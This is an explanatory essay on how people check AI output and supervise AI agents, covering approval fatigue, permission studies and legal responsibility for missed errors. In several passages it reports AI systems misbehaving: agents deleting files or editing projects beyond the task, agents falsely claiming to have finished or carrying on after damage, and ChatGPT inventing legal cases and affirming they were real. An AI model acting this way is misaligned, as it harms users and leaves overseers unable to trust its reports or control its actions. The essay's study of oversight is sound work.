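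A checker contributes more when she and the AI make mistakes on different cases. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that people and AI systems made systematically different errors on written cases, and that groups of several people and several systems did best. But people and AI can still make many of the same mistakes. In Cusacovich and colleagues' consultations without the assistant, its suggestion was hidden from the doctors. The suggestion was wrong in 47 of these consultations, and the doctors made the same mistake in 19 of the 47. A doctor asked to check those 19 suggestions would probably have agreed with the AI.

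Copies of the same AI system share errors much more than people do. A hundred officers working separately will misread different forms in different ways. But if a hundred councils use one system that misreads a form, they will all get the same wrong figure, and comparing figures with a neighbouring council won't reveal the error.

The case for keeping a person involved is usually strongest in situations where nobody has tested the AI. In *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, Toma and Yusupov (2026) cite evidence that most AI systems for radiology lost some accuracy when researchers tried them on outside data. They also cite evidence that software for reading wrist X-rays could fail badly on children, whose bones are still growing. A doctor can see that the patient is a child and treat the software's reading with more caution.

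But a person won't necessarily notice. In 2021 Liu, Lai and Tan gave people and an AI system examples unlike those it had learned from, and the teams still did no better than the AI alone. Dell'Acqua and colleagues' consultants had the interview notes in front of them. In unfamiliar cases, a checker is most useful if she has information the AI lacks and knows the case is unfamiliar.

An employer can divide the work between a person and an AI instead of having the person check all or none of the AI's output. Suppose 80 briefings in a hundred are routine and 20 are unusual. The AI gets 95% of the routine ones right but only 45% of the unusual ones, or 85% overall, while the officer gets 70% of both kinds right. If the AI writes the routine briefings and she writes the rest, 90 in a hundred will be right, which is more than either would get right alone, and nobody has to check anything. If she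 mistakes five of the unusual briefings for routine ones and leaves them to the AI, the figure falls only to 88.75.

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis gives some support for dividing work like this. Synergy was higher when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the analysis was exploratory and can't show that the division caused the improvement. Toma and Yusupov share Bainbridge's worry about lost practice. In the example, the officer's 70% on unusual briefings may depend on practice she used to get from the other 80 briefings.

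## What does checking become when AI agents act for the user?

A wrong figure in a chatbot's answer does no harm until someone uses it. An AI agent can run commands, edit files and send messages, so it may already have acted on a mistake by the time the user sees anything. The user has to check the agent's actions as well as its text, and some actions leave no trace in the finished work.

Users can approve each action before it happens, approve a plan at the start, watch the agent and interrupt it, or inspect the result. Many people combine these. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews with developers that produced nearly the same list, but with limits set in advance instead of approval for each action.

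### One task, supervised four ways

Suppose the council has a program that turns ticket records into monthly passenger numbers, and the program counts some tickets twice. A developer asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent works for 20 minutes and makes three mistakes. It treats any two journeys on the same ticket and the same day as duplicates, so it wrongly removes return journeys. It runs a clean-up script that deletes a folder of old ticket records that had no backup. It also gets a date wrong, so the program leaves out the last day of every month.

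If the developer approves each action, she sees one command or edit at a time. Forty requests at 15 seconds each take her ten minutes, and she can't do much else in between because the agent waits for her answers. She may well spot the wrong date. The clean-up request shows only the script's name, so she would have to open the script to learn that it deletes the folder. She will probably miss the mistake about return journeys, because each edit correctly carries out the wrong idea.

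The agent's plan is half a page of ordinary English and takes her about three minutes to read. It includes the rule that journeys with the same ticket number and date count as duplicates. Reading that rule is her best chance to remember that return tickets could match it. But the plan doesn't mention the deletion or the wrong date, because both came up later, and the agent may not stick to a plan she has approved.

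Watching the commands and messages scroll past as the agent works takes up to 20 minutes of her attention. It works best for mistakes that unfold slowly, such as the agent rewriting parts of the program that she never mentioned. Deleting a folder takes less than a second, so by the time she reads the command, she can only stop whatever comes next. If she answers email in the meantime, she will miss more, as people did in the flight simulators when they had other tasks to do at the same time.

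When she checks the result, she sees a list of the changed lines, the test results and the new passenger numbers. She can probably find the wrong date in 15 minutes. If she compares the totals with the bus company's return, she can also find that journeys are missing. But the deleted folder isn't in the list of changes, because it was never part of the program.

Approving the plan and inspecting the result would together take 18 minutes and probably catch both mistakes in the program, but neither would save the ticket records. The main reason to approve individual actions is to prevent harm like this, which a later check can't undo.

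### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before every command and file change, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97% in the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It attributes these rates to *approval fatigue*, in which people who have to approve many requests stop paying close attention to them.

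An approval rate alone can't show whether a user catches dangerous requests, because most requests are harmless and deserve approval. Suppose one of 1,000 requests is dangerous. A developer who refuses that one and 29 harmless ones approves 97.0% of requests. If she refuses the same 29 but approves the dangerous one, her approval rate is 97.1%.

An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with an agent, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, and about 5% refused when it came after 50 or more requests.

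The testers had little to lose because they were working in a test environment, and developers might be more careful with files from their own projects. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. In addition, the experiment supports a product setting that Anthropic was promoting. This setting, called auto mode, uses software to check each action and block those that look dangerous, and it blocked 89% of the same commands. But a conflict of interest doesn't easily explain the testers' decline over a session, which is what we would expect from fatigue.

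Users understandably tire of approval requests that seldom matter. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents took through the company's public API were irreversible. At that rate, a user who approved 250 actions would approve about two irreversible ones. The estimate is rough because it relies on Claude's classification of nearly a million actions, often without information about the surrounding systems.

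Many requests also leave out what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents mishandling files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

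They found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the agent asked, but the request gave the user too little information. At least six cases involved both problems. A request to run a file called setup.py, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains, which even a developer who reads the whole request can't see.

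These reports can't show how often agents cause harm, because people rarely post about sessions where nothing went wrong. They also can't show that asking for approval would have prevented these cases. If the users had refused harmful requests at the same rate as the paid testers, they would have stopped only about 11 of the 80.

Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that people would read requests more carefully if they got fewer of them. In this experiment, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, some of which went beyond what the work required (overreach). Some participants approved each action, some had an AI model review the actions, and others wrote rules in advance for what the agent should always do, never do or ask about.

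People with standing rules got fewer requests about overreach but approved more of them, and they blocked less overreach overall than people who approved each action. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules, users had personally approved 133. The rules left many decisions for later. Every action involving private data was overreach, but 23 of the 35 people with rules told the agent to ask about such actions, and only ten told it never to take them. Users may have assumed that a request was reasonable because they had told the agent to ask, but Yan did not test that.

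The quickest way to stop an agent's permission requests is often to grant a permission that is too broad. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent search for a price list and clicks "Always Allow". The permission applies to the search tool, so it also covers a later search through all her personal files. In a study with 16 participants, people chose lasting permissions 3.5 times as often when they could limit them to certain files or recipients. This shows that people like limited permissions, but not that they would set the right limits at work.

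### What developers say they do

In one of two autumn 2026 surveys of developers' habits, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Forty-eight per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 34% that they skimmed them, and 21% that they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reading everything would defeat the point of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

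About three-quarters of the respondents checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than other requests, and 70% supervised the agent more closely when the work was important or risky. 69% interrupted or redirected the agent while it worked, 52% checked the result afterwards, and 40% let it run with little active monitoring. Respondents could choose several answers, so some of those who let the agent run probably also checked the result.

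Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found less evidence that people match their checking to the risk. They asked how often developers approved seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading passwords, without close review. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one of these types without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance.

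How carefully a developer reviews code is therefore a poor guide to how carefully she approves an agent's actions. She can read code after the agent has finished, return to it, and compare the old lines with the new, but to judge an action she has to predict its effects in the middle of the task. However, developers who inspected the changed lines reported reviewing four of the seven types of action more closely, perhaps because they had something concrete to look at.

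Approving an action without close review is sometimes reasonable, as with the hundredth run of the same test. But developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported less close review than others for six of the seven types. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents also reported approving actions without close review more often than those who did not (70% versus 43%). This gap could arise because heavy users hear about more problems and approve more actions, but it remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

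Both surveys rely on volunteers' descriptions of themselves. Wu and colleagues also discarded most of their online submissions because they were duplicates, suspiciously fast or otherwise unusable. People probably overstate how careful they are, and the testers who approved a dangerous command might well have said in a survey that they read requests carefully.

In this survey, 83% of developers said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Tracking changes across files, sessions or agents was among the hardest. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. This problem gets worse as agents produce more code for people to review.

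### Do experienced users check less, or check differently?

Anthropic has published the largest dataset on how people supervise agents in practice, drawn from Claude Code sessions in late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode existed. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent take every action without approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also stopped the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops), compared with 5% for new users.

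Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise. New users approve each step and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, users who approve more actions automatically are sensibly shifting from checking each step to checking where the work is going. The alternative is that they got tired of clicking and stopped supervising. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gave the interruptions less weight, noting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

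The increase in interruptions from 5% of turns among new users to 9% among experienced users could reflect longer turns rather than closer attention. If experienced users gave the agent tasks with twice as many steps per turn and interrupted at the same rate per step as new users, they would interrupt nearly 10% of turns.

The reasons for interrupting are also mixed. By Claude's own classification, users stopped it in 32% of cases to add technical context or correct it, and in 17% because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had all the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they intervened when the agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% did so when it was about to run a risky command. Users seem to watch mainly to keep the agent on task, so watching may not do what approval was supposed to do.

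The usage data also compare different people, and those who stay for 750 sessions may have been more relaxed about automatic approval from the start. The two increases are separate averages, so the people who stopped approving each action may not be the ones who interrupted more.

Still, the data suggest that experienced users don't simply stop watching, since people who had stopped would interrupt less. Wu and colleagues' survey makes it hard to conclude much more. Developers who gave agents more freedom tended to review requests less closely, and the survey found no sign that they compensated with more safeguards. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did. Some developers have probably switched from checking steps to checking outcomes, while others have stopped checking steps without starting to check outcomes.

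### When is it enough to check the outcome?

Automatic approval is reasonable if the user can both recognise the agent's mistakes in the result and undo them. A user who doesn't notice that something is missing won't restore it from a backup.

The value of checking depends partly on whether the agent's actions can be reversed. Suppose one in a hundred of the developer's tasks includes a harmful deletion, and reading all forty requests takes ten minutes and catches half of these deletions. If she can restore the files in 20 minutes, reading saves her an average of six seconds per task. If the files are gone for good and take 40 hours to replace, reading saves an average of 12 minutes per task, slightly more than the ten minutes it takes.

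But if habit has reduced her catch rate to the testers' 13.6%, reading saves only about three minutes, so it's worthwhile only if she spends less than five seconds on each request. She would do better to approve the routine actions automatically and spend a minute on the one she can't undo. If that check caught 80% of the deletions, it would save 19 minutes on average. But a person or program would first have to identify which action can't be undone.

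Ordinary coding often meets the first condition, because developers keep earlier versions of their files. Edits inside a project are usually easy to review and reverse, so approving each one adds little. Files elsewhere on the computer may have no earlier version. Among the cases in Zhong and colleagues' reports where it was clear whether the files were recoverable, 31% were easy to put right, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% involved some permanent loss. People are more likely to report serious losses than minor problems, so permanent loss is probably much rarer in everyday use.

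Software can also make more actions reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. With it, the council's ticket records would still exist at the final review, and the list of changes would show their deletion. In eight of 11 tests with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the user could still accept or reject the changes. The file system can't undo actions such as reading a password or sending an email.

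The second condition depends on what the user knows. The council's developer can compare the new passenger numbers with the bus company's return, but a colleague who can't read code and doesn't know the return exists can see only that the program runs. Asking the agent how the work went is a poor substitute for checking it. In 68% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent responded, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of the developers said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

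Since August 2026, automatic approval has increasingly meant that software does the checking. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans that month, and in October announced the same for most of its Claude apps. This is probably an improvement for someone who was clicking "approve" out of habit. Anthropic wrote that an earlier version was arguably a step back for someone who carefully reviewed every action, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

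Software also can't determine whether the result is what the user wanted. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent also changed others. It had permission for every edit. The developer's agent likewise had permission to remove return journeys from the passenger count, and no check for dangerous commands would have stopped it.

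Much of this evidence comes from programming, which made up nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample. Programmers can usually run tests and restore old files. The transport officer has no equivalent of either if she asks an agent to email her report to the committee. She can approve the agent's earlier steps automatically, as long as she checks the finished report before the agent sends it.

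## Who is responsible for an error the user missed?

If the wrong bus figure reaches the committee, councillors will probably ask the transport officer why she didn't check it, because her name is on the report and software can't be disciplined. Whether that is fair depends on how much she, the council and the software's developer could each have done about the error.

### Responsibility without control

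David Woods's 1985 article *Cognitive Technologies*, from a Westinghouse research centre, considers a hypothetical computer adviser that collects facts from its user and offers a solution. Its designers have concentrated on making the solutions usually correct. The user feeds it data and filters out its bad answers.

The user is responsible for the outcome and can in principle overrule the machine. Woods doubted that this authority was real in practice, because the user can only accept or reject a finished solution. He called this a responsibility/authority double-bind. Some users escape it by rejecting every solution, perhaps after finding reasons to call the machine unreliable. Others leave the decision to the machine, because the consequences of overruling it and being wrong would be too serious for them.

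The officer is in a similar position. If she wrongly overrules the software, she has to explain why she thought she knew better than a system the council had paid for, and if she wrongly follows it, she has to explain why she didn't check. Woods noted that people who refer a problem to a human specialist generally hand over authority and responsibility together. A family doctor who sends a patient to a heart surgeon, for example, isn't responsible for the operation.

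*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person can be blamed after an accident for a system's failure despite having had limited control over it. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who absorbs this blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

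In 2009 Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and a pilot had pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning came back. Airbus had already begun replacing the sensors on this model, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

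The pilots and operators did make serious mistakes, which Elish doesn't deny, but she argues that they were blamed out of proportion to their control. That is hard to judge without a measure of control, so people can apply the term "moral crumple zone" to any verdict they dislike. Elish does give a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses if technicians typed commands quickly. The press blamed the computer. By then, investigators had spent months on the causes, and the technicians couldn't have seen the fault. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents.

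The 2018 death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Arizona fits that description. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and didn't rule out charges against the safety driver, who had been looking down. Investigators later found that Uber's software had misclassified the pedestrian, and that the Volvo's built-in automatic braking was switched off while that software drove. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

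### Do machines get the credit and people the blame?

Elish and Hwang (2015) argue in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* that, in the history of aviation, automation has been given credit while pilots have remained responsible. When an American military aircraft crossed the Atlantic under automatic control in 1947, *Time* magazine credited "the Brain" and reported that the crew had played cards. But American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld this.

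In one case that Elish and Hwang describe, a court blamed a pilot for not switching on an autopilot that would have handled the turbulence behind a jet. In another, the plaintiffs argued that the crew had knocked an unguarded autopilot switch. The manufacturer won because the court treated the manual's warning about the switch as a kind of guard. Certification rules allow a pilot three seconds to begin correcting an autopilot malfunction during cruise and one second during an approach to landing. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies supporting those times.

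Some of their cases went the other way. After an autopilot malfunction injured a passenger, an appeal court required the airline to prove that it could not have known about or prevented the cause. In another case the manufacturer lost because there was good evidence that the autopilot had failed, but such evidence seldom survives a crash. Courts may therefore have blamed pilots partly because nobody could prove what the machine had done, not because they thought machines were infallible.

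The legal scholar Andrew Keane Woods raises a different objection in *Robophobia*, arguing that people routinely prefer humans to machines that perform better, in hospitals and courts as well as on the roads. This fits the experiments on algorithm aversion, but it doesn't refute Elish and Hwang. People can distrust a machine before it is adopted and still blame its operator after an error, especially when the operator is the only person present.

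### What users agree to

Chatbot providers' contracts usually make users responsible for checking output. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 required users to evaluate output for accuracy before using or sharing it, with human review where appropriate. Anthropic's consumer terms in 2025 told users not to rely on output without confirming it independently. For most users outside Europe, OpenAI also limited its liability to $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous year, whichever was greater.

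Both companies also display a short notice that the system can make mistakes. The notice is easier to find than the terms, but it applies equally to every answer, so it can't help the officer choose which of forty statements to check. Neither the notice nor the terms include an error rate for bus statistics. (Whether such warnings change what people do is a separate question.)

A contract binds only the people who agree to it, so OpenAI's terms don't bind passengers who lose their bus because of a wrong figure. Consumer law in many countries also limits the liability a company can exclude. Providers can accept more responsibility when customers want it. Since 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI have promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims over AI output, but they don't generally make the same promise about accuracy.

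### Invented cases and an invented refund

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York court held two lawyers responsible for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them was researching a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca and had asked ChatGPT for similar cases. He also asked it whether one of the cases was real, and its answer was yes. The other lawyer signed the filing without checking the citations. Both stood by the cases after Avianca's lawyers couldn't find them.

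In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for assistance, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He dismissed the passenger's claim the same day because it was filed too late.

The lawyers could have looked up each case in a legal database, which would not have shared ChatGPT's mistake, and they were free to delete any citation. They were therefore not a moral crumple zone. Woods's double-bind hardly applies when a checker can get independent evidence and has full authority to act on it.

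AI-invented material kept appearing in court cases after the fine. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such material, mostly false citations. It listed more than 500 decisions by the end of 2025. The count leaves out inventions that nobody noticed or that no court wrote about, so we can't use it to measure how often lawyers fail to check. Many of the decisions concern people representing themselves. They have the same duty to check, but it is much harder for them to fulfil because they may have neither a subscription to a legal database nor the training to use one.

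In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the company that deployed the chatbot had to pay. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Air Canada's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, didn't allow this. When he claimed the difference in fare, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him.

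In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply to many companies that answer customers through a chatbot.

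A lawyer has a professional duty to verify what she files, but an airline passenger has no such duty to check what the airline tells him. The council's officer is closer to the lawyer. If a resident asked the council's chatbot about a bus and got a wrong answer, the resident would be in Moffatt's position and the council in Air Canada's.

### A distracted driver and a carmaker

*Benavides v. Tesla* is a harder case because both the user and the provider could have done more. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) separates the accepted facts from the disputed ones.

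On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S along a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, on. He pressed the accelerator, which took the car to 62 miles per hour, and the dashboard displayed a warning that the cruise control would not brake. About a minute later, he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked vehicle, which struck two people beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

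McGee accepted that watching the road was his job, even with Autopilot on. The owner's manual restricted the steering feature to highways and limited-access roads and required a fully attentive driver. Neither side disputed that in the last five seconds McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash.

Tesla had been better placed to intervene during the previous three months. McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in that time, many of them less than ten minutes apart. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and continued using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but gave him no extra training and didn't significantly restrict his use of the system. It also let drivers turn on Autopilot where this went against the manual's instructions. Before the crash, the car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the parked vehicle, but it sounded no alarm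 and did not brake.

Before McGee bought the car, Tesla claimed in a commercial that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". There is no evidence that he saw it. But the claim gives the car credit for the driving while leaving the person liable, the pattern Elish and Hwang describe.

Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, but Judge Beth Bloom let the claims about design and warnings go to trial. She held that McGee's admission did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). She also noted that drivers might have trouble finding information about Autopilot's risks in the manual on the car's touchscreen. The court in the autopilot-switch case had accepted a warning in a manual as sufficient. If other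 courts follow Bloom, AI companies may have to show that users could reasonably find their warnings, not just that the warnings existed.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla (The Express Tribune, *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash*, 2025). It set compensation at $129 million, including $42.6 million from Tesla, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla therefore owed about three-quarters of the total award, although it had only a third of the fault. McGee was not a defendant in the trial. The plaintiffs had sued him separately and settled, according to Fortune (2025).

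Tesla is still contesting the verdict. It has argued that a pre-trial agreement would in any case limit the total to $172 million, which the plaintiffs dispute (Michigan Public, 2025). In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). The plaintiffs told the appeal court in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict and blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

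In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla argue that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that a manufacturer need not warn people of an obvious danger such as not watching the road. The plaintiffs said Tesla should have monitored drivers by camera and restricted where Autopilot worked, and the business groups reply that neither was customary. The plaintiffs also said Tesla should have made the car brake for hazards outside its lane, which the groups say would have caused some cars to brake unnecessarily.

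General Motors had sold a system with camera monitoring and geographical limits since 2017, which weakens the point about custom. The groups' point about causation is stronger, because the plaintiffs' own experts accepted that switching Autopilot off would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone anyway.

These cases only partly support Elish and Hwang's claim. The lawyers in *Mata* took the blame but deserved it, Air Canada could not pass its chatbot's error on to a customer, and the jury in Florida blamed both sides. But people who sue successfully are not typical. *Benavides* was the first fatal Autopilot case to go to trial in which the victim was outside the car, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking, and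 the jury cleared Tesla. The part of the claim about credit also holds up fairly well for supervised cars, because when a driver prevents a collision, Tesla's crash statistics count the drive as safe miles for the software.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Courts usually divide responsibility after somebody has suffered harm. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties in advance for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, interpret their output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

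Article 14 also mentions automation bias by name. Providers must enable overseers to stay aware that they may tend to rely on output automatically. For systems that identify people remotely from faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A recruiter who can see that a ranking is wrong but needs a manager's permission to change it would therefore lack the necessary authority.

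On paper, these duties address both sides of Woods's double-bind. The Act also requires providers to state a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions, which most chatbot notices don't do. But the Act sets no minimum for the share of errors reviewers must catch or the time they have for each decision. Awareness is also a weak safeguard, since the doctors in Pakistan followed planted errors despite their AI training.

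How well Article 14 works will not be clear for some time. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to separately listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. An AI-written report on bus passengers probably isn't high-risk, so even then Article 14 would not cover the officer's work.

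### Can a rule make people able to check?

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks rules like this can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that required or encouraged people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect. The policies can therefore legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can buy a tool with known faults, point to the employee who is supposed to catch them, and blame her when she doesn't.

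Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that its staff can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence.

The experiments give Green's premise considerable support, since even people who knew a tool was fallible often accepted its errors. But people did better when errors were easy to see, as in the maze studies, and the lawyers in Judge Castel's case could have caught every invented case with a search.

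Defenders of human oversight can therefore reply that it works when people have enough time, real authority and evidence that doesn't come from the system. This seems right, but it supports Green's proposal more than it refutes it. If oversight works only under certain conditions, an agency should have to show that its staff work under those conditions. A council could plant 50 known errors in practice reports and count how many its officers find. If they find only ten, the council can't cite their review as a reason to trust a faulty tool.

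*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several reasons to involve a person in an automated system, including correcting errors, making the system more resilient, justifying its decisions, protecting the dignity of the people affected and providing accountability. An official who rarely catches a mistake may still be able to explain a decision to a rejected applicant or take over when the system breaks down. Green's criticism applies best when a policy promises that an official will correct errors but gives the official only the means to be accountable for them. Such a policy creates a moral crumple zone before any error occurs. Elish told MIT Technology Review that regulators should look beyond the algorithm at the whole system, which would include asking whether it sets its operators up to fail.

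### Users or providers?

The best reason to give users the duty to check is that they know what the output is for. The officer knows that the 12% will help decide whether people lose their bus service. The software's provider can't tell her request from a pupil's homework, and it may not have access to the bus company's return. If it had to pay for every consequence of a wrong figure, it would have to charge the pupil more to cover the council's risks or refuse to answer questions about buses. Responsibility also gives the officer a reason to spend five minutes on a check that mostly benefits other people.

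The best reason to give providers more of the duty is that they can see how the system fails across many users and can make checking faster for all of them. Suppose 10,000 officers each check 100 figures a year, and a link to the right page of the source would cut each check from five minutes to one. The links would save about 67,000 hours a year, so they would be worth building even if that took the provider 5,000 hours. No single officer could build them, and each would save less than seven hours a year. A provider has less reason to do this work if its terms make users responsible for checking.

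These arguments are compatible because they concern different duties. A provider can reasonably be held responsible for measuring and disclosing its error rates and making output easy to trace, and a user for comparing an important figure with a source she can open. Both arguments leave out the employer, which usually decides how much time the user has for checking. Checking forty statements at five minutes each would take the officer 200 minutes, so if the council gives her ten, it is limiting her to two statements.

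## What helps errors get caught?

People catch more errors when wrong answers look different from right ones, or when they can quickly compare an answer with evidence from elsewhere. Telling them to be careful helps less, and it can make them reject right answers too.

A measure for catching errors should lead people to accept fewer wrong answers while still accepting right ones, and the improvement should be worth the time it takes. For example, a council could keep every wrong bus figure from its committee by banning the software, but it would lose all the right figures too.

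Suppose a tool gets a share *p* of its answers wrong, and each wrong answer that people accept costs *L* minutes. A new measure lowers the share of wrong answers they accept by *a*. It also lowers the share of right answers they accept by *b*, and each right answer they reject takes *R* minutes to replace. If the measure adds *t* minutes to every answer, it saves time overall when

*paL* > (1 − *p*)*bR* + *t*.

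Suppose one bus figure in forty is wrong, and each wrong figure that is accepted takes up 300 minutes of the council's time. A measure that cuts the acceptance of wrong figures by 20 percentage points saves an average of 1.5 minutes per figure. Suppose it also adds half a minute of work per figure and cuts the acceptance of right figures by 5 percentage points, and each rejected right figure takes ten minutes to replace. The measure then adds about one minute per figure, which is less than it saves, so it is worth having. If only one figure in a hundred is wrong, the same measure saves 0.6 minutes per figure and still adds about one, so it takes more time than it saves.

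Most experiments use aids that are wrong a quarter to half of the time. They therefore tend to favour measures that make people suspicious.

### Making people think first

Doctors and pilots use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgements. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) explains that designers of AI tools have borrowed the idea. Their *cognitive forcing functions* are steps that make people think before they accept a suggestion.

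Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations, but it misidentified the ingredient a quarter of the time. Some people saw the suggestion at once. Others had to choose first and could then change their answer, some had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they clicked a button.

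When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using the forcing designs. The first group found the right ingredient 8% of the time, and the second group 27%. People without AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so the forcing designs prevented only about half of the drop in accuracy.

Across all questions, the forcing designs made no detectable difference to accuracy (57% right, compared with 56%). The gain on wrong suggestions alone should have raised the total by almost five points, so people using these designs probably did somewhat worse when the AI was right. By a rough calculation, they found the ingredient in about 67% of those cases instead of 72%. That difference may be chance, but the experiment is better evidence that forcing reduces over-reliance than that it improves decisions.

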